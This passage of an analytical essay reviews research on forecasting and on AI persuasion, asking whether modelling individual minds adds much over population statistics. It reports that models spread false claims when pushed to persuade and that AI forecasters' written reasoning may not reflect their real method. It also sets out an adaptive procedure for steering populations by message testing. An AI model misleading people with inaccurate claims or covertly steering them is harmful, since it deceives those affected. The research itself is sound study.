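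Standardised scores, which compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question, would largely solve this problem. Chang and colleagues label the scores in the table as standardised, but they look like raw Brier scores. Standardised scores should average about zero, and elsewhere in the paper that year's averages are −0.08 for trained forecasters and −0.01 for untrained ones. In the table, every score listed for the principles is positive, as are both groups' overall averages. If the scores are raw, differences in question difficulty could explain some of the gap between 0.17 and 0.36. Chang and colleagues also describe the significance tests as using standardised scores, so the tests may be sounder than the averages.

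Those tests treat every explanation as independent, although the same people wrote many of them, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The people who ticked the boxes were trained volunteers working alone, not superforecasters, whom the organisers had moved to their own teams. Chang and colleagues caution against concluding that the other principles played no role, because they designed the principles to work together.

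Chang and colleagues make a better case for base rates with an example from 2003, when American intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Only about 4 per cent of countries had nuclear weapons, and about 13 per cent had nuclear, chemical or biological ones. In the Middle East the figure was about 17 per cent. The agencies' assessments mentioned no such rate, and Chang and colleagues argue that the gap between these rates and near-certainty should have made analysts hesitate. That is right, although 17 per cent would have been too low a final estimate for a country that had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. The base rate was a reason to ask how strong the specific evidence was, and that evidence turned out to be poor.

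### What better forecasters write

Researchers can study forecasters' explanations directly instead of relying on tick boxes. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to estimate how likely an explanation was to use a comparison class. The program looked for words such as "average", "year" and "last". It was fairly crude, and its estimates correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's ratings.

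Karvetski and colleagues begin with two answers to a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expected forecasters like the second to do better over many questions, though they accept that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison class. The answer turned out to be no, but North Korea tested a medium-range missile on 2 October, two days after the deadline.

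Use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy in two sets of forecasts. The correlation was 0.18 in the 2019 tournament, which had 485 forecasters recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks, and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project, which had 69,263 explanations. Accuracy also correlated with *dialectical complexity*, a measure of how much someone weighs conflicting considerations instead of only listing reasons for one side. That correlation was 0.20 in the tournament and 0.28 in the Good Judgment Project.

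These results support the finding on comparison classes, and this time the accuracy scores allowed for question difficulty. The links are modest, though. A correlation of 0.32 means the use of comparison classes accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Longer explanations tended to score higher on both measures, and the forecasters who wrote them were somewhat more accurate, but the two measures predicted accuracy significantly better than length did.

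Superforecasters used comparison classes more than others, but this was not the main difference between them and other trained forecasters who worked in teams. Karvetski and colleagues found comparison classes much less useful for telling these two groups' explanations apart than for telling trained people's explanations from untrained people's. Dialectical complexity, quotations and links to sources also helped to distinguish superforecasters from the other teams. Superforecasters used slightly fewer third-person pronouns, such as "he" and "they", in explanations of the same length. This may mean that they wrote less about particular people, but it's weak evidence, because a forecaster can write a whole paragraph about Putin's motives without using a pronoun.

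A good explanation can combine both kinds of model. Karvetski and colleagues quote another forecaster's answer to the North Korean question, which scored 4 out of 7 on a broader scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for a blunter answer. This forecaster described a repeated cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid, and recalled that talks had followed the 2017 tests. The forecaster also thought that North Korea might feel forgotten while President Trump was busy elsewhere, and that too much attention could get it into trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely. A restriction on modelling leaders would leave the cycle and the dates but remove most of the reasons for thinking that this year might be different.

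The tick boxes were a poor guide to what people had written. In the fourth year of the project, forecasters' own reports of using comparison classes correlated with the program's estimates at only 0.29. The program's estimates also predicted accuracy better than the self-reports did (0.33 against 0.15). Since Chang and colleagues relied on the boxes, their results for the other principles, including power players, could be just as noisy. Bad labelling could have hidden a real benefit or harm from thinking about power players.

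Another experiment from that year suggests that forecasters lose some accuracy when they have to answer for their method instead of their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) told some forecasters they would be judged on how well they followed the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines, and others that only accuracy would count. Both groups had the same training. The forecasters judged on accuracy did better, and their lead grew over the ten months. The others were better at sharing useful knowledge. The guidelines were only prompts and included both kinds of model, so the experiment didn't test a ban on either, but it does suggest a reason to be careful about prescribing methods.

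### Predicting what people in a conflict will decide

Thinking about minds should help most when the outcome depends on what a few people decide. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, have tested this with real conflicts from business and politics. Participants read a description of the dispute and the parties to it, then choose from a short list what the parties eventually decided. Choosing at random is right about 28 per cent of the time.

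People do badly at this without help. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by novices about eight conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and more experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones. The researchers also asked novices to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how often each decision would occur, but this did not help, presumably because a made-up frequency contains no more information than the guess it replaces.

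Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, notes that game theorists forecast conflicts correctly only 28 per cent of the time. They should have had an advantage, because they study how people with conflicting interests respond to one another. Green (2017) added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, in case the earlier selection had been unfair to them. Over eight conflicts, game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time, and students using their own judgement 32 per cent.

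*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) is the most direct test of mental-state modelling. Green and Armstrong asked 27 postgraduates at a naval college, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to put themselves in each party's place and think about how that party would see the situation. Both groups were right about a third of the time over nine conflicts, so doing so barely helped. This agrees with the laboratory experiments on perspective-taking.

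Two other methods worked better. In *structured analogies*, experts list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one is, and record how it ended. Someone else turns these lists into a forecast by a fixed rule. This is a reference-class method for cases where the class has only a few members. In an experiment that Green and Armstrong published in 2007, forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. In the other method, small groups of students act out the conflict. They take roles, read about the situation and negotiate with one another, and the researchers use their decision as the forecast.

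| Method | Conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own judgement | 8 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 8 | 31% |
| Imagining oneself in each role | 9 | about a third |
| Structured analogies, with experts | 8 | 46% |
| Acting out the roles, with novices | 9 | 60% |

The rows cover slightly different sets of conflicts, and eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, so the exact percentages could easily change with other cases. Still, the gap between acting and imagining is large. Armstrong notes that in Green's earlier experiments, with more than 1,100 participants, role-play improved accuracy over the other methods in five of six situations. In an account for Knowledge at Wharton, he wrote that he had never seen another forecasting method produce such large improvements. (He had promoted role-play for years, so independent replications would be valuable.)

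One plausible reason for the difference is that a person imagining a conflict alone has to work out what each side will do and how the other will respond at every step. Role-players only have to respond to the last thing said. They also get angry or dig in, as the real parties might, while someone sitting alone may expect everyone to be reasonable.

The role-players knew very little about the actual people involved, and relied on a short description of the role and their general understanding of how people behave in that position. In the four-cell table, this is a model of mental states for people in general. A rule against modelling minds would forbid it, but a rule against modelling identified individuals might not. Language models could easily act out many such conflicts, much like the simulation tool in Forethought's sketches. The student experiments suggest that these simulations might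 not need personal files on the real actors, although they don't show that a language model would play the roles as well as people do.

### When it matters who the leader is

Role-play might work less well for a dictator who decides alone and is unlike most people. Forecasters would then need to know about him in particular, but only if leaders affect what their countries do. If a country's circumstances largely determine its actions, a behavioural model of countries would be enough.

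In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. A bad economy can bring down a government, so they studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. Growth rates changed more after these deaths than chance would explain, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

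So a model of the leader should be most useful where few people can overrule him. But economic growth over several years is different from a single decision to go to war. And even if a new leader makes a difference, forecasters may not be able to predict what it will be.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was such a decision, and base rates gave little guidance. Full-scale invasions of one large country by another are very rare, which suggested a low probability, but Russia had more than 100,000 troops near the border. The obvious narrower class was earlier Russian build-ups there. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and sent forces into eastern Ukraine, and in spring 2021 it massed troops and then withdrew many of them. Counting 2014 as an invasion gives one in two, which Laplace's rule converts to a probability of 50 per cent. Counting only full-scale invasions gives none in two, which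 the rule converts to 25 per cent.

Western intelligence services disagreed about whether Russia would attack. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* the following month that the Americans had been right to predict an attack. French analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would be enormously costly and that Russia had other options. They used a mental-state model with the usual assumption of rationality. They were right about the cost but apparently wrong to assume that Putin knew it too. The food-truck model avoids this error because it allows for mistaken beliefs.

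American officials had better information about this case. On 18 February President Biden, citing US intelligence, said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. The Americans' advantage seems to have come more from evidence of Putin's plans than from greater insight into his character. The same agencies were then wrong about how the war would go. That forecast involved judging the minds of a whole population, and American intelligence chiefs later acknowledged that they had underestimated the Ukrainians' will to fight.

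The case shows that a forecaster restricted to counting would have given a middling probability on a question where governments badly needed a better answer. It also shows that modelling one leader can make a forecast worse, since a confident but mistaken theory of Putin would have moved a forecaster from 50 per cent towards zero. This is only one case, and people remember it partly because so many analysts got it wrong.

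### AI forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI systems could compete with very good human forecasters. An AI system has won the Metaculus Cup, an online public forecasting contest where people and AI systems answer the same questions. Winning a contest with many entrants takes some luck as well as skill, so the win doesn't prove that the system is better than the best people, but a weak forecaster would have been very unlikely to win.

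ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, allows a broader comparison. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a language model cannot have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. (These are Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. Always answering 50 per cent would score about 0.25.) The institute's trend line suggested that language models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, give or take a year or so. Developers have since released much stronger models.

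A good score on ForecastBench doesn't show that a system can model leaders' minds. About half of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, temperatures and counts of violent incidents, and a system can answer many of these from past data alone. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where a system that sees the current market price can do well by staying close to it. That price may reflect other people's careful thinking about a leader, so the system could benefit from their thinking without being able to model the leader's mind.

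Reading an AI's explanation is not enough to settle the matter either. AI forecasters often start with a base rate and then discuss what the main actors want, as their developers may have told them to, but this written reasoning may not be what produced the forecast. Human forecasters' reports of their own methods only weakly matched what they had written, and there is no good reason to trust an AI's account of its own methods more.

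A more informative test would give the system the same questions with and without information about the leaders involved, such as their speeches, past decisions and private aims. Researchers could then compare its accuracy on questions that depend on one person with its accuracy on questions about totals. Removing names from the prompt would not be enough, because a language model given a description of a Russian build-up near Ukraine will identify the leader responsible, and it has already learned a great deal about him from its training data.

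## Whether knowing the individual makes persuasion stronger

If manipulating someone depends on knowing how she thinks, an AI should be much less persuasive when it knows nothing about the person it is talking to. Researchers can test this by running the same system with and without personal details and comparing how far people change their minds. In the largest experiments of this kind, the details made very little difference. (The experiments measure persuasion in general, fair or unfair, because it is much easier to find out whether someone changed her mind than whether anyone manipulated her into it.)

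### Personal details and plain facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 19 language models to try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The effect is the difference in average agreement between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

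The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. First, they put the participant's starting rating and written explanation of it into the model's prompt. Second, they fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine more facts, such as the participant's age, education, party and trust in AI. Third, they trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, with or without the personal details. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind most.

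Personal details added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the effect across all three methods, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any study. Several changes unrelated to the individual added much more.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal details | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
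| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (two open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |

The comparison with facts and evidence is the clearest because only the instructions changed. A model told just to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.34 points, while one told to provide a lot of facts and evidence raised it by 10.60 points, or 27 per cent more.

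Hackenburg and colleagues also tried instructions that depend more on understanding the listener. In *deep canvassing*, the persuader draws out someone's views before arguing with them. In *moral reframing*, the persuader presents a policy as an expression of values the listener already holds. Both did significantly worse than the basic instruction. This fits poorly with the idea that persuasion depends on modelling a mind, although deep canvassing may need more time than these short conversations allowed.

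The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation was a much better predictor of its effect. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effect between experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among models that their developers had already trained for conversation. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction changes more about a conversation than its number of claims. The results are therefore good evidence that information matters, but they don't prove that it accounts for the whole effect.

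Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that a fact-checking system rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. But a model can evidently mislead many people without any information about them, by making more claims than it can keep accurate.

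### Why the gain might be so small

A persuader gains from knowing the listener only if different people respond to different arguments and he can tell who responds to which. Suppose he has two arguments. The first would move half of his audience by 12 points and the other half by 4, and the second would do the reverse. If he uses the same argument on everyone, the average effect is 8 points. If he always picks the right one, it is 12. If he picks the right one 55 per cent of the time, it is 0.55 × 12 + 0.45 × 4, or 8.4 points. (The figures are invented, but that gain of 0.4 points is close to the real one.)

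The small gain could therefore mean that most people respond to much the same arguments, or that people differ but the models could not tell how. The second possibility is plausible for demographic facts, which barely improved Claude's predictions of survey answers in the study by Park and colleagues. It is less convincing for a participant's explanation of her opinion, which ought to contain a good clue about what would change it.

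How useful the boundary is depends on which explanation is right. If people mostly respond alike, withholding personal information from AI will never protect them much. If they respond differently, withholding it could matter more as models get better at working out what a given person will respond to.

Even without personalisation, the model could read everything participants typed during the chat, so the experiment measured only the added value of a file prepared beforehand. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, a difference of about three points. Some of that advantage may have come from answering participants' objections, though a conversation also has room for many more facts. A rule against keeping personal files would leave this advantage in place, as it would have done for Cicero in Diplomacy.

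### Beating the experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with unusually persuasive people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. To find out whether persuasion has an equivalent of superforecasters, the researchers also held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI.

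| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the figures are in percentage points. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the improvement in their own performance was small enough to be due to chance.

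The researchers then made the AI write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as the elite debaters, who had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each. Without these limits, the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

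This is fairly strong evidence that the AI did not win by understanding its listeners better than the debaters did. Slowing a model down does not remove any ability to work out what someone believes, and the slowed AI kept people talking for as many turns as before. If its advantage had come from insight into the person, some of that advantage should have remained. The test is imperfect because a persuader limited to 50 words has less room to use any insight. Participants also felt less understood by the slowed AI, although their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much.

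The human persuaders were also no more persuasive in conversations where they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These made up 71 per cent of their conversations.

Making more claims may even substitute for knowing the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to include one that appeals to the listener. Suppose each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of persuading her. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 per cent, with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37. A persuader who understood her could pick the right claim immediately, but an AI that can write 300 words in a second has little need to choose, because it can include many claims.

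The AI was also better than the canvassers at raising money. In the last experiment, both asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, an approach it could use on anyone.

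None of these experiments compared an AI with a profile of the listener to an AI without one, so they don't measure what a profile would add. They do show that an AI can use a method that would work just as well on a stranger and still outdo experts.

### Where personal details helped

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence that personalisation makes persuasion stronger. Participants held short online debates with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received a few facts such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher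 than with a human opponent, with a confidence interval from 26 to 161 per cent. Without the facts, GPT-4's lead over people was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The 64 per cent figure compares an AI that had personal data with people who didn't, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of being GPT-4. It therefore doesn't prove that personal data makes AI persuasive, though people often cite it as proof. The result was clear with the data and unclear without it, but the two estimates may not be far apart, so this doesn't establish that the data made the difference. The experiment was also small compared with the British one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports that each comparison between GPT-4 and people involved 300 participants.

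Hölbling and colleagues looked for experiments that directly compared language models with human persuaders. Seven met their criteria, with 17,422 participants in total, and on average the models and the people were equally persuasive. Only one of the seven, the debate experiment, tested personalisation. The meta-analysis therefore cannot tell us whether personalisation works, and Hölbling and colleagues list it first among the subjects that need more research. (Their criteria made the shortage look somewhat worse than it is, since they excluded experiments that compare a personalised AI with a general one but include no human persuaders.)

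Other results are mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites four studies by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles worked better than untailored messages. It also cites research by Argyle and colleagues in which personalised messages worked only a little better than a well-written general message.

In the first of Meguellati and colleagues' own experiments, 400 people compared advertisements by a language model and by human experts, all tailored to a personality trait. They preferred the model's advertisements 51.1 per cent of the time, which is no better than a tie. In the second, 800 people compared advertisements that used general principles, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and preferred the AI's versions 59.1 per cent of the time. This shows that AI can beat human advertisers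 without personal information. Neither experiment shows how much that information would have added, because neither compared a tailored advertisement with an untailored one. Comparing the two results doesn't reveal the effect of tailoring either, because both measure AI against humans and the second experiment used images as well as text.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, made the missing comparison. They showed Americans six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5. Each participant saw general posts, posts written for people who shared their age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and posts written for someone unlike them. For example, a young, religious, left-wing woman might see an appeal written for an older, non-religious, right-wing man. Participants could then divide a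 ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than general ones, but more than posts aimed at the wrong kind of person. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly personalised posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 per cent for general posts and 11.0 per cent for wrongly personalised ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post.

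Caffier and colleagues used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments but replaced the human ones. Students and researchers in the behavioural sciences wrote the first human posts for all kinds of people, while members of the public wrote the second for people like themselves. This change may explain why personalisation helped only in the second experiment, although chance could too. The researchers found no significant sign that personalisation helped human posts more than AI ones. In both experiments, participants rated GPT-4.5's correctly personalised posts almost the same for persuasiveness as its general ones, and its wrongly personalised posts clearly lower.

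This gives a persuader a reason to be careful with personal information. If a correct profile makes a message only slightly more persuasive and a wrong one makes it less persuasive, a general message can be the better choice unless the profile is very reliable. But the wrong profiles here were wrong about nearly everything, and real mistakes would usually be smaller.

### Reading a person's state

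The personal details discussed so far were all fairly permanent facts about a person. A manipulator may care more about the person's current state. A lobbyist who waits until an official is exhausted needs to know when she is tired, but hardly anything about her politics.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sensed but Not Told*. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size while they argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements after every reply, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without saying so. Participants learned about this only after their first two conversations.

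Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as much more persuasive when it had the measurements, averaging 3.75 on a seven-point scale against 2.33 without them. Once they knew, the difference shrank to a third of a point. Across all the conversations with a clear starting opinion, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. The researchers found no clear change in this effect once participants knew about the sensing, but 24 people are too few to rule one out.

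The effects are large compared with those of demographic facts, but the measurements may not have caused them. Wei and colleagues always added or removed the measurements and the instructions together. With both, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, and that style may persuade everyone better. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heartbeat. If it remained just as persuasive, it would be using a general technique, but if it became less persuasive, that would be some of the best evidence yet that reading an individual matters.

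### Persuading without theory of mind

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, lists several abilities that might make the models persuasive, including theory of mind, wide knowledge, cheap and rapid writing, and personalisation. The experiments with debaters point to knowledge and speed as the more likely explanations, but they didn't measure theory of mind.

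Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, using a game called MindGames. The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by selecting which facts about them to reveal. Which facts will work depends on what the target already knows and wants, so a good persuader starts by asking. The target was a program that drew only rational conclusions from the facts it received, so charm and eloquence were useless.

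People did 11 per cent better at this than o1-preview, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. When the persuader knew the target's preferences from the start, o1-preview did better than people. So the model could plan around preferences it had been given, but was poor at discovering them. GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness in the game that Xie and colleagues used.

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), extended the comparison to human targets. Against the rational program, language models again did very well when they had a description of the target's mind, and worse than chance when they had to discover it. In a second experiment, people played the part of the program, and a third measured whether people's real opinions about the policies changed. The models beat human persuaders in the second and third experiments, even when they had to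 find out what the target knew and wanted.

A developer who tested a model only against the rational program would have concluded that it persuaded poorly unless someone gave it information about the target. The proposed boundary rests on the same assumption about AI in general, but the assumption was wrong for real people, who presumably also respond to confidence, fluent writing and a large number of reasons. It may be closer to the truth for an official with expert advisers and a settled idea of what she wants, because a persuader has to find the fact that matters to her, as with the program.

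### When there is only one target

The experiments mostly measured averages over large groups, and a small average effect can include large effects on a few people. If personal details made no difference to 98 per cent of people but added 20 points for the other 2 per cent, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about the same as in the British experiments. A political campaign could reasonably ignore a gain that small, but a lobbyist who needs one official's vote would want to know whether that official is among the 2 per cent.

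He would also have more information. The richest profiles in these experiments contained a short explanation of an opinion and nine other facts. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews contained much more, and an assistant with access to someone's email for several years would have still more. None of the experiments above gave a persuader comparable private information, so they provide little evidence of how useful it would be.

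The persuaders were also strangers who talked to each person briefly. In the 2026 study of experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI companion or assistant can bring up the same topic every week, keep a record of what worked, and become someone's usual source of advice. Jones and Bergen point out that language models can be used to ask users about themselves and store the answers, which could allow more personalisation over a long relationship than any campaign has managed. Two of Barnes's cases of dangerous persuasion involved such a relationship, and these experiments tested neither.

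The researchers also paid people to take part in the experiments. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone to read the message, and personal details might help more with that than with the argument itself. A busy official might read only 50 words, which is about what the slowed AI had and too few to make 37 claims in case one works. A good profile could be most useful here, but the researchers didn't test the slowed AI with one.

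Finally, most of the persuasion was fairly open. The models argued for a political position or asked for a donation, and participants could see what they were being asked to think or do. Some deceptions, by contrast, require facts about a particular person. Someone forging a message from an official's old colleague has to know that the colleague exists, and a believable message has to sound like him and mention something the two of them share. Targeted scams generally fool a larger share of their recipients than mass mailings do, although a mass mailing can still fool more people in total because it reaches many more.

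## Steering people with population statistics alone

If a message changes the decisions of only 2 per cent of its readers, sending it to 10 million people changes 200,000 decisions. The sender can find out which message works best by counting the responses to each, without knowing who those 200,000 people are or why they responded.

### Testing messages

Suppose a campaign wants 10 million people to apply for a postal vote. It writes several messages, sends each one to 10,000 of them chosen at random, and sends nothing to another 10,000. If 1,000 people apply in the group that got nothing and 1,200 apply in a group that got a message, that message raised applications by 2 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.44 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The campaign then sends the most effective message to all 10 million.

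About 1.2 million people will apply, including about a million who would have applied anyway. The campaign's organisers can't tell which applicants the message persuaded. They also can't tell whether it attracted 2 per cent of people and put nobody off, or attracted 3 per cent and put off 1 per cent.

A test like this sends weak messages to as many people as strong ones. An adaptive test wastes fewer recipients:

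1. Send each message to a small random batch of people.
2. From the responses so far, calculate the probability that each message is the best.
3. Divide the next batch between the messages in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Add the new responses to the counts and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 people respond to one message and 120 out of 1,000 respond to another. There is about a 92 per cent chance that the second message is better, so a program sends it to about 92 per cent of the next batch of people. If its lead was luck, later results will correct the mistake. The program can run this procedure by keeping two totals for each message, the number sent and the number answered.

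*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes very large tests of the fixed kind. In one, 28 teams of scientists designed texts to encourage Walmart Pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine in autumn 2020. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 700,000 patients to receive one of 22 texts or none. All 22 increased vaccinations, and the most effective one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Follow-up experiments only later suggested that a sense of exclusivity was part of the reason.

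The winning message in a large test usually looks more effective than it is, because luck as well as merit helped it win. If 22 messages each had a true effect of 2 points and were each tested on 10,000 people, the top result would be about 2.6 points on average. Duckworth and Milkman recommend correcting for this by shrinking the estimate, a form of the partial pooling that the card player used.

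Psychologists helped write the Walmart texts, so ideas about minds entered the process, but only as a source of messages to test. A tester could also get messages from a language model, or use one to predict which messages would work best, as Hewitt and colleagues did. Clever wording may add little. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (2024) estimated that its texts produced 33,864 extra COVID-19 boosters, and that a standard reminder achieved about 80 per cent of the benefit of the best intervention.

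### The Lucas critique

There is an old argument that statistics can't support this kind of steering. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas examined the large statistical models that governments used to forecast the economy and compare policies. He accepted that they forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

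Lucas observed that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, corrected them when recent errors were all in the same direction, and mostly ignored data from before 1947. These habits make sense if the relationships in the economy slowly change. A forecaster who keeps adjusting for those changes can be accurate about the next few months and still be unable to predict what a policy will do over many years.

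Some of the drift comes from people changing their behaviour. The statistical relationships summarise decisions people made based on what they expected to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the relationships the government used to choose it. For example, past data suggested that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment rises again.

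Lucas also used the example of household spending, drawing on Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, meaning what they expect to earn over the long run. Suppose that share is 90 per cent, and that half of the past variation in people's incomes was permanent and half temporary. In the data, spending will then rise by 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 pence, for each extra pound of income. A government that relies on this figure will expect a payment of £100 to raise spending by £45. But people will spend only a few pounds a year of the payment if they know it is a one-off, and £90 if they believe it will come every year, so the government can't predict the effect without knowing what people believe about the payment.

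If this argument holds in general, a system limited to population statistics could forecast people's behaviour but not steer it in new ways, which would support the proposed boundary. But the model Lucas called for describes the aims and expectations of consumers in general, so it belongs in the same cell of the four-cell table as the campaign handbook. Even if he was completely right, steering a population in new ways would require knowledge of how people think, but not knowledge of any individual.

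### What experiments can replace

A randomised experiment avoids much of the problem because it tries the new policy on real people. If they become suspicious or expect the offer to end soon, the measured effect includes their reaction. In the 2024 vaccination study, experts and members of the public had high expectations for free rides to the pharmacy, but the rides added no measurable benefit to the reminders. The researchers could discover this without a correct theory of why people stay at home.

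Experiments can't replace a model of people's aims when an action can happen only once. A central bank, for example, can't devalue the currency for a random half of the population. Duckworth and Milkman say that messages and incentives are easier to assign at random than laws or policies, and that most megastudies have tested things like texts, emails and small incentives for no more than a month or two.

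Steering a single person is equally difficult. The lobbyist can't send a message to the official and compare her with an identical official who didn't get it. He could experiment on other legislators, but with only 500 of them, the standard error in the postal-vote example rises to about 2.8 points, too large to detect a 2-point effect. Nobody can use an experiment to predict how people will respond to a situation it didn't include, either, such as the first weeks of a new kind of war.

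A message that works well in a trial may also stop working once others copy it. When every shop sends a text saying that something is "waiting for you", recipients learn what to expect, which is Lucas's objection again. A tester who keeps running an adaptive test will notice the decline and switch to another message, much as the economic forecasters kept re-estimating their equations. That works if people learn slowly and the tester can tolerate some failures.

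### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecaster can influence people without sending them a message designed to persuade. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

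Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases a model will meet come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with 𝒟(*θ*), the distribution that results when someone puts a model with settings *θ* into use. They define the model's *performative risk* as its average error on the cases that it helps to create:

PR(*θ*) = E_{*Z* ∼ 𝒟(*θ*)} [ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)]

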